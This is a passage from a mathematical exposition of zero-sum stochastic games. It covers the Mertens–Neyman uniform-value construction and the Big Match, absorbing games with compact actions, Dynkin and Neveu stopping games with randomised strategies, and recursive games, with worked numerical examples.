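$$Z_t=v_{\lambda_t}(k_t)-\varphi(\lambda_t).$$

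After a payoff above the target, the first term may fall, but φ falls by about as much or more. After a payoff below the target, φ may rise, but the value of the state rises by about as much or more in expectation. These comparisons involve two approximations. The discount rate changes between stages, and the account moves in steps rather than continuously. Each approximation costs at most $\varepsilon\lambda_t$, while the bonus adds $4\varepsilon\lambda_t$. Altogether,

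$$E\big[Z_{t+1}-Z_t\mid\text{past}\big]\ge2\varepsilon\lambda_t,$$

so $Z_t$ is a submartingale whatever Player 2 does.

The construction needs bounded variation because φ must be finite. Laraki shows that φ is finite by exchanging the order of integration, which turns the area under the first term of $D$ into $12/\varepsilon$ times the integral of ψ. That integral is finite. Player 1 can make $\varphi(\lambda_1)$ less than ε by starting with a small enough $\lambda_1$.

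The guarantee on payoffs follows in three steps. Since φ is never negative, the expected value of $v_{\lambda_t}(k_t)$ stays above $v_{\lambda_1}(k_1)-\varepsilon$. Player 2 therefore cannot steer the game into bad states on average.

$Z_t$ is never more than 1, yet it gains at least $2\varepsilon\lambda_t$ on average at each stage, so the expected sum of all the rates $\lambda_t$ is at most $1/\varepsilon$. The rate is $\lambda_1$ whenever the account is at its lowest level, so the expected number of stages at that level is at most $1/(\varepsilon\lambda_1)$, even in an endless game. This bound limits how often the rule writes off part of a shortfall, which happens when the account would otherwise drop below that level.

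At all other updates, the payoff equals the target plus the change in the account minus $4\varepsilon$. Over $T$ stages, the changes add up to $d_{T+1}-d_1$, which is not negative. The average payoff therefore falls below the average target by at most $4\varepsilon$ plus the total write-offs divided by $T$, and the expected total of the write-offs stays bounded as $T$ grows. After allowing for the remaining errors, Renault obtains an expected average payoff of at least $v(k_1)-8\varepsilon$ for every sufficiently large $T$, where $v(k_1)$ is the limit value. How large $T$ must be does not depend on Player 2's strategy.

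Player 2 can use the same construction with the roles reversed, so the game has a uniform value, which equals the limit of the discounted values. Laraki notes that the same proof covers the lower limit of the running averages in an endless game.

In the version that Mertens and Neyman summarised in 1982, Player 1 keeps λ fixed for a block of stages before updating it, and the blocks are longer when λ is smaller.

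### The rule in the Big Match

In the Big Match, $v_\lambda=1/2$ for every λ, so we can take $\psi=0$. Then $D(\lambda)=1/\sqrt\lambda$, the discount rate is $1/d^2$, and Player 1 absorbs with probability

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}=\frac1{d^2+1}.$$

In this example, ε = 0.025 and the account starts at 10. While play continues, the account rises by 0.6 after each 0 and falls by 0.4 after each 1, unless it is already at 10. The table compares this rule with Blackwell and Ferguson's counter starting at $N=9$. Player 2 chooses 0 twice and then 1, and Player 1 has not yet absorbed.

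| Stage | Player 2 chooses | Account | Chance of absorbing | 1968 counter | Chance of absorbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.99% | 9 | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0 | 10.6 | 0.88% | 10 | 0.83% |
| 3 | 1 | 11.2 | 0.79% | 11 | 0.69% |
| 4 | 1 | 10.8 | 0.85% | 10 | 0.83% |
| 5 | 1 | 10.4 | 0.92% | 9 | 1.00% |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 0.99% | 8 | 1.23% |
| 7 | 1 | 10 | 0.99% | 7 | 1.56% |

Under both rules, the probability of absorbing is close to the inverse square of a running total, and it falls after good results. The guarantees also have the same form. While play continues, $Z$ is $\frac12-\frac1d$, and the guarantee of the 1968 counter is $\frac12-\frac1{2(c+1)}$. At stage 5, for example, $Z$ is 0.4038, and its expected next value is 0.4046 if Player 2 chooses 1 and 0.4045 if Player 2 chooses 0.

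The 1968 counter makes the two expectations equal to the present guarantee, while Mertens and Neyman's rule lets them exceed it. Mertens and Neyman's rule also reacts more slowly to a run of 1s. If Player 2 always chooses 1, the counter forces absorption by stage 10, but under their rule the account stays at 10 and Player 1 waits about 101 stages on average to absorb. If Player 2 always chooses 0, the probability that Player 1 eventually absorbs, and therefore loses, is about 16% under the account rule and 10% under the counter.

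The general proof needs far larger numbers than those in the table. For ε = 0.01, Renault's conditions require a starting account above 7,200, so Player 1 initially absorbs with probability about one in 52 million. The proof then guarantees an average of 0.42 only for matches of hundreds of billions of stages. The 1968 counter with $N=6$ guarantees 0.42 in every match of at least 350 stages. The gap arises because the proof's estimates have to work for every finite game and nobody has tuned them to the Big Match.

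### What else the construction covers

*Constant Payoff Property in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with a Finite Horizon* (2024) notes that when both players use Mertens–Neyman strategies in a long game, the expected average payoff over the first tenth of the stages, the first half, or any other fixed initial fraction is close to the value. These strategies are not Markov in general, so the paper uses a different construction for its own theorem.

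The Mertens–Neyman proof uses only two properties of $v_\lambda$, and Mertens and colleagues state the result for any family of values $w_\lambda$, one for each state and each λ, that has both. First, $w_\lambda$ has bounded variation in λ near 0. Second, for every small λ, the one-shot game with weight λ on today's payoff and weight 1 − λ on the continuation values $w_\lambda$ is worth at least $w_\lambda$ in every state. Player 1 can then guarantee the limit of $w_\lambda$ as λ goes to 0.

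This makes the construction useful even where the discounted values are hard to analyse. *Uniform Value for Recursive Games with Compact Actions* (2016) applies it to recursive games, which pay nothing until absorption. According to *The Modified Stochastic Games* (2017), Neyman adapted it in 2003 to games with several players. For every ε, each player has a strategy that secures, to within ε, the most they can guarantee whatever the others do. These individual guarantees do not produce an equilibrium, however. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) lists as an open problem whether uniform equilibrium payoffs exist in finite games with three or more players.

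### Absorbing games with infinitely many actions

Bewley and Kohlberg's algebra works only with finitely many actions, because each action adds inequalities. If the players choose numbers from an interval, there are infinitely many inequalities and the elimination theorem does not apply.

For absorbing games, Rosenberg and Sorin found the limit value in 2001 without this algebra. They studied the Shapley operator. Sorin's *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* defines it as the rule that turns any continuation values into the value of the resulting one-shot game. The limit value of an absorbing game is the point where the operator's derivative changes sign, as in Kohlberg's derivative test.

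Their result allows compact action sets if payoffs and transition probabilities are continuous in each player's action when the other's is fixed. But it gives only the limit value, not a strategy for a game of unknown length.

Mertens and colleagues supplied the strategy in 2009. They first simplify the absorbing states, of which there may be infinitely many. If no payoff exceeds $A$ in absolute value, they can replace any absorbing state worth $v(z)$ with a lottery that pays $A$ forever with probability $\frac12(1+v(z)/A)$ and $-A$ forever otherwise. This leaves the expected payoff unchanged.

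They then take $w_\lambda$ to be the constant $v-\varepsilon$ in the non-absorbing state, where $v$ is Rosenberg and Sorin's limit. The first condition holds because a constant has no variation. The second holds because the derivative is positive below $v$, so for small $\lambda$ the one-shot game with continuation value $v-\varepsilon$ is worth at least $v-\varepsilon$. Player 1 can therefore guarantee $v-\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon$. The function $D$ reduces to $1/\sqrt\lambda$, as in the Big Match.

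Mertens and colleagues left open whether compact action sets guarantee a value in games with several non-absorbing states. Renault cites a 2013 counterexample by Vigeral in which even the limit value does not exist.

### A proof from approachability

Joon Kwon, Yijun Wan and Bruno Ziliotto also allow compact action sets in *Time-Dependent Blackwell Approachability and Application to Absorbing Games*, but they need neither the Mertens–Neyman theorem nor a prior proof that the limit value exists.

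Their Player 1 uses only two mixed actions. The risky action $x_\lambda$ is optimal in the discounted game for one small discount rate λ, and the careful action $x_0$ is a limit of these optimal actions as λ goes to 0. At stage $t$, Player 1 puts weight $a_t$ on the risky action and $1-a_t$ on the careful one. The discount rate stays the same throughout the game, and Player 1 responds to the past only through $a_t$.

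Player 1 has two aims, which are to receive good payoffs before absorption and to avoid absorption into a bad state. For each action $j$ of Player 2, let $b(j)$ be the stage payoff under the careful action, and let $c(j)$ be the probability of absorption under the risky action times the expected absorbing payoff. If we measure payoffs so that the limit value is just above 0, the optimality of $x_\lambda$ implies

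$$\lambda\,b(j)+(1-\lambda)\,c(j)\ge0.$$

The two numbers therefore cannot both be negative. Whenever Player 2's action gives a bad stage payoff, the risky action offers a gain through absorption.

This suggests using Blackwell's approachability theory, with one coordinate for losses through absorption and another for shortfalls in stage payoffs. In Blackwell's method, Player 1 checks how far each accumulated total exceeds its target and chooses an action that doesn't push the totals further in that direction, whatever the opponent does. The simplest version fails for two reasons. Player 1 cannot control the stage-payoff coordinate, because $b(j)$ does not depend on $a_t$. And a single loss through absorption affects every later stage, so its share of the average does not shrink as the match gets longer.

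Kwon, Wan and Ziliotto deal with both problems by capping $a_t$ at $\mu_t=\varepsilon t^{-3/4}$, which shrinks over time. They multiply the shortfall at stage $t$ by $1-a_t/\mu_t$, which gives Player 1 some control over the shortfall, and prove that this has little effect on the average payoff. They also let the measure of distance change over time. This keeps the total loss through absorption below $3\varepsilon$ at every stage, while only the average shortfall has to become small.

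In the Big Match, let $L$ be the accumulated loss through absorption and $S$ the accumulated shortfall, with negative totals counted as 0. Apart from a small correction, the formula for the weight becomes

$$a_t=\mu_t\cdot\frac{\mu_tS}{\mu_tS+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}L},$$

with $a_t=0$ when both totals are 0. If Player 2 always chooses 0, there is never a shortfall, so Player 1 never absorbs and wins a point at every stage. If Player 2 always chooses 1, only $S$ grows, and from the second stage on Player 1 uses the largest permitted weight. The probabilities of absorbing then shrink like $t^{-3/4}$, slowly enough that their sum is infinite, and Player 1 eventually absorbs with a win. If Player 2 mixes the two choices, a larger $L$ makes Player 1 more careful and a larger $S$ makes Player 1 bolder.

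For payoffs between −1 and 1, measured so that the limit value is ε, the strategy guarantees at least $-8\varepsilon$ in every match of at least $256\,\lambda^{-4}\varepsilon^{-12}$ stages. For ε = 0.01, this is more than $10^{26}$ stages.

The proof also shows that the limit value exists. Player 1 can uniformly guarantee the upper limit of $v_\lambda$ and, by symmetry, Player 2 can hold the payoff to the lower limit. Player 1 cannot guarantee more than Player 2 can hold the payoff to, so the two limits are equal.

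Player 1 must observe Player 2's actions to compute $L$ and $S$, but needs only the stage payoffs to use the rule of Mertens and colleagues. The approachability proof also covers only absorbing games. Kwon, Wan and Ziliotto hope to extend it to wider classes of stochastic games, where $L$ would no longer be enough because play can move between several states without being absorbed.

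## Zero-sum stopping games: value and strategies from discounted games

In a stopping game, or Dynkin game, each player's only decision is when to end the game. The payoffs for ending it can vary from stage to stage and may be random, so the players can face a different payoff table at every stage. Bewley and Kohlberg's algebra does not apply because it requires finitely many tables. In *Stopping games with randomized strategies*, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2001) proved that these games have a uniform value, equal to the limit of the discounted values, if the payoffs satisfy one condition on their size. They also built near-optimal strategies from the discounted games.

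### Dynkin's game and Neveu's version

Eugene Dynkin introduced the first version of these games in 1969. Two players watch a random sequence of payoffs $r_1,r_2,\dots$ and a second sequence that determines which one of them may stop at each stage, so they can never stop together. When one of them stops at stage $n$, Player 2 pays Player 1 $r_n$. Dynkin proved that the game has a value if the largest payoff in absolute value has a finite expectation. If Player 1 is always the one who may stop, the game reduces to the ordinary problem of one person choosing when to stop.

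In 1975, Jacques Neveu dropped the permissions and let both players stop at any stage. The version with three payoff sequences is now the usual one:

| | Player 2 continues | Player 2 stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 continues** | play goes on | $b_n$ |
| **Player 1 stops** | $a_n$ | $c_n$ |

Player 1 gets 0 if nobody ever stops. Kifer (2012) points out in *Dynkin Games and Israeli Options* that payoffs can replace rules about who may stop at each stage. A very low $a_n$ deters Player 1 from stopping at stage $n$, and a very high $b_n$ deters Player 2.

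Neveu proved that a value exists if $a_n=c_n\le b_n$ at every stage. Guo (2020), in *On Dynkin Games with Unordered Payoff Processes*, presents the proof for games with a last stage under the weaker condition $a_n\le c_n\le b_n$. Suppose that the rest of the game is worth $f$ if both players continue. The order of the payoffs then leaves three cases:

- If $f<a_n$, Player 1 stops. Player 2 does best to continue, because $a_n\le c_n$, so the value is $a_n$.
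- If $a_n\le f\le b_n$, neither player gains by stopping, so the value is $f$.
- If $f>b_n$, Player 2 stops. Player 1 does best to continue, because $c_n\le b_n$, so the value is $b_n$.

Neither player ever has to randomise. The value at stage $n$ is

$$V_n=\min\{b_n,\ \max\{a_n,\ E[V_{n+1}]\}\},$$

where the expectation uses everything the players know at stage $n$. Player 1 stops as soon as $V_n=a_n$, and Player 2 as soon as $V_n=b_n$.

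Kifer used this recursion to price game options, also called Israeli options, which he introduced in 2000. The holder of such an option can exercise it at any time, and the seller can cancel it by paying the holder the exercise payoff plus a penalty.

For example, suppose a share costs 100 today and rises or falls by 10 on each of the next two days with equal probability, and interest is zero. Exercising pays 100 minus the share price, or nothing if the price is above 100, and the penalty for cancelling is 3. The option will be worth 10 tomorrow if the price falls to 90 and 0 if it rises to 110, so waiting is worth 5 today. Exercising today pays 0 and cancelling costs 3, so the value is $\min\{3,\max\{0,5\}\}=3$ and the seller should cancel at once. Without the right to cancel, the option would be worth 5.

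### Why the players may need to randomise

The argument fails if stopping together is worse for Player 1 than stopping alone. Rosenberg and colleagues use the example $a_n=b_n=1$ and $c_n=0$ at every stage. Player 1 gets 1 if one player stops before the other, and 0 if both stop together or neither ever stops.

Suppose each player must choose a stopping stage without randomising. If Player 1 commits first, whether to a particular stage or to never stopping, Player 2 can make the same choice and hold the payoff to 0. If Player 2 commits first, Player 1 can get 1 by stopping at a different stage. Player 1 can therefore secure only 0, while Player 2 cannot hold the payoff below 1, so the game has no value in fixed stopping stages.

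Yasuda (1985), in *On a randomized strategy in Neveu's stopping problem*, relaxed Neveu's condition by letting the players randomize. A randomized stopping strategy gives the probability of stopping at each stage if nobody has stopped before. These probabilities can depend on the payoffs and other random events the players have observed. Yasuda showed that, with these strategies, the recursive equation for the value has a solution, and that every discounted game has a value whatever the order of the payoffs.

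Players can also randomise by drawing a complete stopping plan before the game begins. Solan, Tsirelson and Vieille (2012), in *Random Stopping Times in Stopping Problems and Stopping Games*, proved that this gives them the same possibilities. If a plan stops at stage $n$ with overall probability $\rho_n$, the equivalent stage-by-stage probability is

$$\frac{\rho_n}{1-\rho_1-\dots-\rho_{n-1}}.$$

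For example, Player 1's optimal strategy in the nine-stage Big Match can take either form.

### The local game and the discounted values

To compare stopping games with other long games, we can spread the payoff over the stages. If play ends at stage $t$ with payoff $r$, Player 1 receives 0 through stage $t$ and $r$ at every later stage. The average over $T$ stages is then $r(T-t)/T$ if $t<T$ and 0 otherwise. With a discount rate λ, the discounted payoff is $(1-\lambda)^t r$.

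At stage $n$, the players face a two-by-two table, which Rosenberg and colleagues call the local game. Its top-left entry is the expected value $f$ of continuing, and its other entries are $a_n$, $b_n$ and $c_n$. Let $G_n(f)$ stand for this table. If $v_n(\lambda)$ is the discounted value from stage $n$ on, then

$$v_n(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{val}\,G_n\big(E[v_{n+1}(\lambda)]\big).$$

As in Shapley's recursion, the factor $1-\lambda$ makes the value unique. The payoffs here may be unbounded, but the argument still works because the supremum of their absolute values has finite expectation.

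The example with $a_n=b_n=1$ and $c_n=0$ is the stop-or-continue game with each payoff starting one stage later. The delay multiplies the discounted value, $1/(1+\sqrt\lambda)$, by $1-\lambda$ and leaves Player 1's optimal action unchanged, so

$$v_\lambda=1-\sqrt\lambda,\qquad x_\lambda=\frac{\sqrt\lambda}{1+\sqrt\lambda}.$$

With λ = 1/100, Player 1 stops with probability 1/11 at each stage, and the discounted value is 0.9.

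As λ goes to 0, the value tends to 1, but Player 1's probability of stopping tends to 0. Under the limit strategy, Player 1 never stops, and gets 0 if Player 2 never stops either.

### Why the limit strategy can fail

Let $v_n$ be the limit of $v_n(\lambda)$ as the discount rate λ goes to 0. To prove that this limit exists, Rosenberg and colleagues start with the upper limit along a sequence of discount rates and show that Player 1 can secure nearly this amount. By symmetry, Player 2 can hold the payoff to nearly the lower limit, so the two limits are equal.

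Raising $f$ never lowers the value of the local game, and it cannot raise that value by more than $f$ itself rises. Letting λ go to 0 in the recursion therefore gives

$$v_n\le\mathrm{val}\,G_n\big(E[v_{n+1}]\big).$$

The limit strategy $x^*$ uses an optimal action of $G_n(E[v_{n+1}])$ at each stage $n$. Let the score be $v_n$ while play continues and the stopping payoff once play has ended. At stage $n$, the expected next score equals the payoff in this game, which is at least $v_n$ because Player 1's action is optimal. The score is therefore a submartingale against every strategy of Player 2.

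If play is certain to end, the final score is the payoff, so $x^*$ secures the full value $v_1$. But if play never ends, Player 1 gets 0 however high the score is. In the example, the score stays at 1 forever when neither player stops.

To build a near-optimal strategy, Player 1 must make sure play ends without lowering the expected score by much. Rosenberg and colleagues give two ways to do this, which they first explain for deterministic payoffs, where the players know every $a_n$, $b_n$ and $c_n$ in advance. We can assume these payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

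Suppose Player 2 never stops. Until Player 1 stops, the score at stage $n$ is the fixed number $v_n$. The score is a bounded submartingale, so it converges with probability one. So either the limit strategy is certain to stop, in which case it is already optimal, or the numbers $v_n$ converge.

In the second case, Player 1 can use the limit strategy until the remaining $v_n$ all lie within $\varepsilon/2$ of one another. If the value at that point is at most $\varepsilon$, Player 1 can keep using that strategy, because a payoff of 0 is at most $3\varepsilon/2$ below any later value. In the remaining case, we can assume that the $v_n$ are this close from the beginning and that $v_1>\varepsilon$, so every $v_n$ is above $\varepsilon/2$.

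### Switching to a smaller discount rate

Player 1 chooses a discount rate $\lambda_0$ small enough that $v_1(\lambda_0)\ge v_1-\varepsilon/3$ and plays optimally in the $\lambda_0$-discounted game. If play reaches a stage $s$ where $v_s(\lambda_0)\le\varepsilon/12$, Player 1 switches to a rate $\lambda_1$ with $v_s(\lambda_1)\ge v_s-\varepsilon/3$. Because $v_s$ is above $\varepsilon/2$, $v_s(\lambda_1)$ is at least $\varepsilon/6$. Player 1 keeps $\lambda_1$ until the $\lambda_1$-discounted value also falls to $\varepsilon/12$ or less, then switches again in the same way.

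Discounting ensures that play ends, because a strategy can have a positive discounted value only if it has some chance of ending the game.

**Play cannot continue forever at one discount rate.** While Player 1 uses λ, the discounted value $v_n(\lambda)$ is above $\varepsilon/12$, and Player 1's strategy secures this value in the discounted game from stage $n$ on. Since no payoff is above 1, the discounted payoff cannot exceed the probability that play eventually ends. So at every stage, this probability is more than $\varepsilon/12$. But if play could continue forever with positive probability, the probability of eventually ending would shrink to 0 as $n$ grew, a contradiction.

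**Play cannot pass through infinitely many switches.** The discounted value is at least $\varepsilon/6$ when Player 1 adopts a new rate and at most $\varepsilon/12$ when Player 1 gives it up. Let $p$ be the chance that play ends in between. The expected score does not fall, so

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{6}\ \le\ p+\frac{\varepsilon}{12},$$

and $p$ is at least $\varepsilon/12$. Player 2 cannot survive infinitely many such periods with positive probability.

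The proof of the payoff guarantee uses the discounted value at the current rate as a score. Between switches, optimality in the discounted game makes the expected next score at least $v_n(\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$, which is more than $v_n(\lambda)$ because the value is positive. At a switch, the score rises from at most $\varepsilon/12$ to at least $\varepsilon/6$, so the score is a submartingale. Since play is certain to end, Player 1's expected payoff is at least $v_1(\lambda_0)$, which is within $\varepsilon/3$ of $v_1$.

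The guarantee is also uniform. If Player 2 never stops, play ends by some stage $N$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Any other strategy of Player 2 can only end play sooner, so the same $N$ works against all of them. Over $T$ stages, the delay before the payoff starts lowers the average payoff by at most $N/T+\varepsilon$.

Player 1 never has to switch when $a_n=b_n=1$ and $c_n=0$ at every stage, because the discounted value is always $1-\sqrt\lambda$. Now suppose that these payoffs apply only at stages 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. At all other stages, Player 1 gets 0 by stopping and 1 if only Player 2 stops, so both players prefer to continue. The limit value is still 1 at every stage, but the good opportunities become rarer. The recursion gives these numbers for λ = 1/1000:

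| Opportunity at stage | Player 1's chance of stopping | Discounted value at the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.873 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.770 |
| 256 | 0.35 | 0.464 |
| 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.185 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 | 0.008 |

At stage 1, the discounted value is 0.887, close to the true value of 1. At stage 4,097, the next opportunity is more than 4,000 stages away, so a player with this discount rate gives it almost no weight. Such a player would stop at stage 8,192 with probability about 1/2, and Player 2 could hold the payoff to about 1/2 by stopping there too.

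For ε = 0.36, the threshold $\varepsilon/12$ is 0.03, and Player 1 switches at stage 4,097. A new rate of about one in eight million brings the discounted value back to about 0.89. Player 1 then stops with probability only about 0.11 at the next opportunity.

### Adding a small chance of stopping

The second method keeps the limit strategy and adds a fixed probability η of stopping at stages where stopping alone gives Player 1 a high enough payoff. It requires infinitely many such stages.

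To see that infinitely many stages have $a_n\ge v_1-\varepsilon$, suppose Player 2 never stops. Player 1 can then receive a payoff only by stopping alone, so any payoff comes from the numbers $a_n$. From any stage $q$, an optimal discounted strategy guarantees Player 1 $v_q(\lambda)$, which is positive for small $\lambda$, so some $a_n$ with $n\ge q$ is at least $v_q(\lambda)$. Letting $\lambda$ go to 0 shows that the least upper bound of the $a_n$ with $n\ge q$ is at least $v_q$. Since $v_q\ge v_1-\varepsilon/2$, at least one of these $a_n$ is at least $v_1-\varepsilon$. This holds for every $q$, so there are infinitely many such stages.

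At those stages, Player 1 stops with probability $x_n^*+\eta$, capped at 1. At all other stages, Player 1 stops with probability $x_n^*$. Play is certain to end, because Player 1 stops with probability at least $\eta$ at infinitely many stages.

The extra chance of stopping costs little, whatever Player 2 does:

- If Player 2 continues, an extra stop pays at least $v_1-\varepsilon$, while continuing would have been worth at most $v_1+\varepsilon/2$. The loss is at most $3\varepsilon/2$, and it can happen only once because the stop ends the game.
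- If Player 2 stops, the extra probability η moves some weight from $b_n$ to $c_n$. These differ by at most 2, so the expected loss is at most $2\eta$. Player 2 can also do this only once.

Starting from the limit strategy's guarantee, Player 1 therefore secures at least $v_1-3\varepsilon/2-2\eta$.

When $a_n=b_n=1$ and $c_n=0$ at every stage, the limit strategy never stops, so Player 1 stops with probability η at each stage. This is the near-optimal strategy described earlier for the stop-or-continue game, and it secures exactly $1-\eta$.

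When the opportunities come only at stages 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, Player 1 adds η only at those stages, because stopping at any other stage gives a payoff of 0, and again secures $1-\eta$. The long gaps affect only how long Player 1 may have to wait. With η = 0.1, Player 1 needs 44 opportunities to bring the chance of not having stopped below 1%, and the 44th comes at stage $2^{43}$, or about nine trillion. The same waiting time works against every opponent, so the guarantee is still uniform.

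### Random payoffs

When the payoffs are random, the values $v_n$ are random too. They may keep changing as the players learn more, and Player 1 may not be able to tell in advance whether they will converge.

The submartingale again limits how much the values can move. With probability one, either play stops under the limit strategy or the values converge. For a sufficiently late stage $N_0$, there is a small chance that play continues past $N_0$ and the values still move by more than $\varepsilon/2$. Player 1 uses the limit strategy up to $N_0$. If the current value is then above $\varepsilon$, Player 1 starts one of the two constructions, and otherwise keeps using the limit strategy.

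Rosenberg and colleagues assume only that the largest absolute values of the $a_n$, $b_n$ and $c_n$ have finite expectations. Events with sufficiently small probability then contribute little to the expected payoff, even if the payoffs are unbounded. Under this assumption, they prove that the switching strategy comes within $7\varepsilon$ of the value in every sufficiently long game. They also prove that the strategy with the extra chance of stopping guarantees the value to within $9\varepsilon$ in the game without a horizon, and they state a uniform version without proof.

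The 2001 paper gives explicit rules for Player 1, but they require Player 1 to know the values $v_n(\lambda)$ or $v_n$, and the paper gives no general way to calculate them. Christensen, Lindensjö and Neumann (2023), in *Markovian randomized equilibria for general Markovian Dynkin games in discrete time*, describe earlier existence results for general stopping games, including the 2001 result, as non-constructive, which is too strong for that paper. They study discounted games in which the payoffs depend on the current state of a random process, and give equations for equilibrium strategies whose probability of stopping depends only on that state.

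### Why Player 1 needs no record of the opponent's moves

In the Big Match, every strategy that ignores Player 2's past choices secures only 0. In Neveu's game, there are no such choices to remember, because if play is still going on, both players have continued at every stage. With deterministic payoffs, both constructions give Markov strategies, since the discount rate or the extra chance of stopping depends only on the stage number. With constant payoffs, the strategies are even stationary. The Mertens–Neyman rule instead changes the discount rate in response to the payoffs Player 1 has received.

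Rosenberg and colleagues extend their theorem to games in which each player has any finite number of actions, which shows that the simplicity does not come only from having a single way to continue. At stage $n$, each pair of actions has its own probability of ending the game and its own payoff if the game ends. Player 1 still gets 0 if play never ends, and the actions have no effect on what the players learn about future payoffs. Player 2 may now have many ways to continue, but Player 1 still doesn't need to observe which ones Player 2 has used.

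The reason is that neither player earns anything before the end. Past actions therefore leave no points to count, and they do not change the rest of the game. We can see the importance of this by removing the points that Player 1 wins in the Big Match before absorption:

| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 predicts 0** | 0 | 0 |
| **Player 1 predicts 1** | 0* | 1* |

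This game belongs to the extended class. Player 2 can keep the payoff at 0 by always choosing 0, so the value is 0 and Player 1 can secure it with any strategy. In the original Big Match, Player 1 would earn a point each time Player 2 chose 0 until absorption. These points raise the value to 1/2, but Player 1 can secure nearly that much only by using Player 2's past choices to decide how much risk to take.

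The switching strategy carries over to the extended class with the same margin of $7\varepsilon$. The hardest part is choosing $N_0$. In Neveu's game, Player 2 delays the end as long as possible by never stopping, so Player 1 can plan for that one strategy. With more actions, there may be no single strategy that delays the end longest. Rosenberg and colleagues instead choose $N_0$ late enough that Player 1 can judge, with only a small chance of error, whether the values will converge. They leave open whether the construction with the extra chance of stopping also extends.

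### How the theorem relates to the earlier ones

A stopping game with constant payoffs is an absorbing game with a stage payoff of 0 before absorption, so Kohlberg's theorem already gives its uniform value. Rosenberg and colleagues do not cite Kohlberg in their 2001 paper. They compare their theorem with Mertens and Neyman's, which covers general stochastic games with bounded payoffs if the discounted values have bounded variation. Their own proof needs no condition on how the discounted values vary with λ.

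The game with opportunities at stages 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on becomes a stochastic game if we treat each stage as a separate state. For any λ, however small, some gap between opportunities is so long that the discounted value just after the gap begins is close to 0, although the value in that state tends to 1 as λ goes to 0. The discounted values therefore do not converge at a common speed in all states. The Mertens–Neyman construction requires a single function with a finite integral that bounds their slopes in every state, and no such function exists here.

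Rosenberg and colleagues also mention a 1993 theorem by Ashok Maitra and William Sudderth on games in which Player 1 receives the upper limit of the stage payoffs. It shows that some stopping games have a value, but its proof is unrelated to discounting and uses transfinite induction, which extends induction beyond the whole numbers.

The 2001 theorem requires both players to have the same information about the payoffs. *Recursive construction of a Nash equilibrium in a two-player nonzero-sum stopping game* (Jacobovic, 2021) explains why backward induction fails when one player knows more. The informed player reveals something about the payoffs by continuing, so the other player's best decision can depend on the past as well as the future.

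## Other games with stopping: recursive games, continuous time and separate payoffs

In the stopping games described so far, the players decide when play ends, but nothing they do affects later opportunities. In recursive games, the players partly control how play moves among several states, and Player 1 still receives nothing until play reaches an absorbing state.

### Recursive games

Hugh Everett introduced recursive games in 1957. He proved that with finitely many states and actions, each player has a stationary ε-optimal strategy for every ε > 0. The stop-or-continue game is recursive, but the Big Match is not, because Player 1 earns points before absorption.

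With infinitely many states, a uniform value may not exist. *Uniform Value in Recursive Games* (Solan and Vieille, 2000) cites Rosenberg and Vieille's result that it does exist if $v_\lambda$ converges uniformly to its limit $v$. Uniform convergence means that for every $\eta>0$ there is a $\lambda_0>0$ such that, whenever $0<\lambda<\lambda_0$, $v_\lambda$ is within $\eta$ of $v$ in every state.

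To see why this helps, let payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and let Player 1 alternate between two ways of playing:

- While $v_\lambda$ is at least a small number δ, Player 1 plays optimally in the λ-discounted game. The expected $v_\lambda$ of the next state is then at least $v_\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, a rise of at least $\lambda\delta$ per stage. Since $v_\lambda$ cannot exceed 1, the expected number of such stages is bounded, whatever Player 2 does.
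- Once $v_\lambda$ falls below δ, Player 1 only keeps the expected value of $v$ from falling, by playing optimally in the one-shot game whose payoff is $v$ at the next state. If play never ends, Player 1 gets 0, which is at most about 2δ below the value. If $v$ climbs to 2δ, Player 1 returns to the discounted strategy.

Each switch loses at most η, the gap between $v_\lambda$ and $v$. A submartingale that never exceeds 1 climbs from δ to 2δ at most about $1/\delta$ times on average, so the expected total loss is small if η is much smaller than δ.

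The game with opportunities at stages 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on fails this condition, but a theorem by Solan and Vieille covers it. They assume countably many states, finitely many actions and, for some $a>0$, only finitely many non-absorbing states whose value in the endless game is at most $a$.

In the simplest case, every state has a value of at least $a$. Player 1 prepares a list of strategies whose errors add up to less than ε, and follows the first until Player 2 could keep the remaining chance of absorption below ε. Player 1 then moves to the second, and so on. As in the switching strategy for stopping games, each strategy must start with a minimum chance of ending play, here nearly $a$. Player 1 switches only when almost all of that chance is gone, so play cannot continue through infinitely many switches. In the general case, Solan and Vieille first replace every state of very low value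 with an absorbing state that pays that value.

Having every value positive does not guarantee that a uniform value exists, as one of their examples shows. Only Player 2 makes decisions. In state $k$, Player 2 can continue, which ends the game at a payoff of 1 with probability $1/2^{k+4}$ and otherwise leads to state $k+1$. Player 2 can also gamble, which leads with equal probability to −1 forever or to 2 forever after a delay of $k$ stages. In an endless game starting from state 1, Player 2 does best to continue forever, which gives an expected payoff of about 1/16. In a game of $n$ stages, Player 2 can continue for $n/2$ stages and then gamble. A payoff of −1 would then last for half the game, while a payoff of 2 would come too late to matter, so Player 1's expected average payoff is less than −1/8. The two values differ, so no uniform value exists.

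In *Recursive games*, Li and Venel (2016) put the condition on the $n$-stage values instead. They assume that for every ε, we can pick finitely many of the functions $v_1,v_2,\dots$ so that every $v_n$ is within ε of one of them in all states. This holds, for instance, if $v_n$ converges uniformly.

Li and Venel's proof begins with games in which every non-absorbing state has a value of at least $M>0$ for some horizon of at most $n_0$ stages. In each round, Player 1 plays optimally for the current state's horizon, stops at a random stage within it, and starts a new round from the state reached. The expected payoff at a random stage equals the expected average over the horizon, so it is at least $M$. Since payoffs are at most 1 and come only after absorption, each round ends in absorption with probability at least $M$. If $M=0.1$ and $n_0=100$, the chance of no absorption is below 1% after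 44 rounds, which take at most 4,400 stages. They reduce the general case to this one. Combined with Rosenberg and Vieille's theorem, Li and Venel's result implies that in recursive games $v_n$ converges uniformly if and only if $v_\lambda$ does.

### Stopping at any moment

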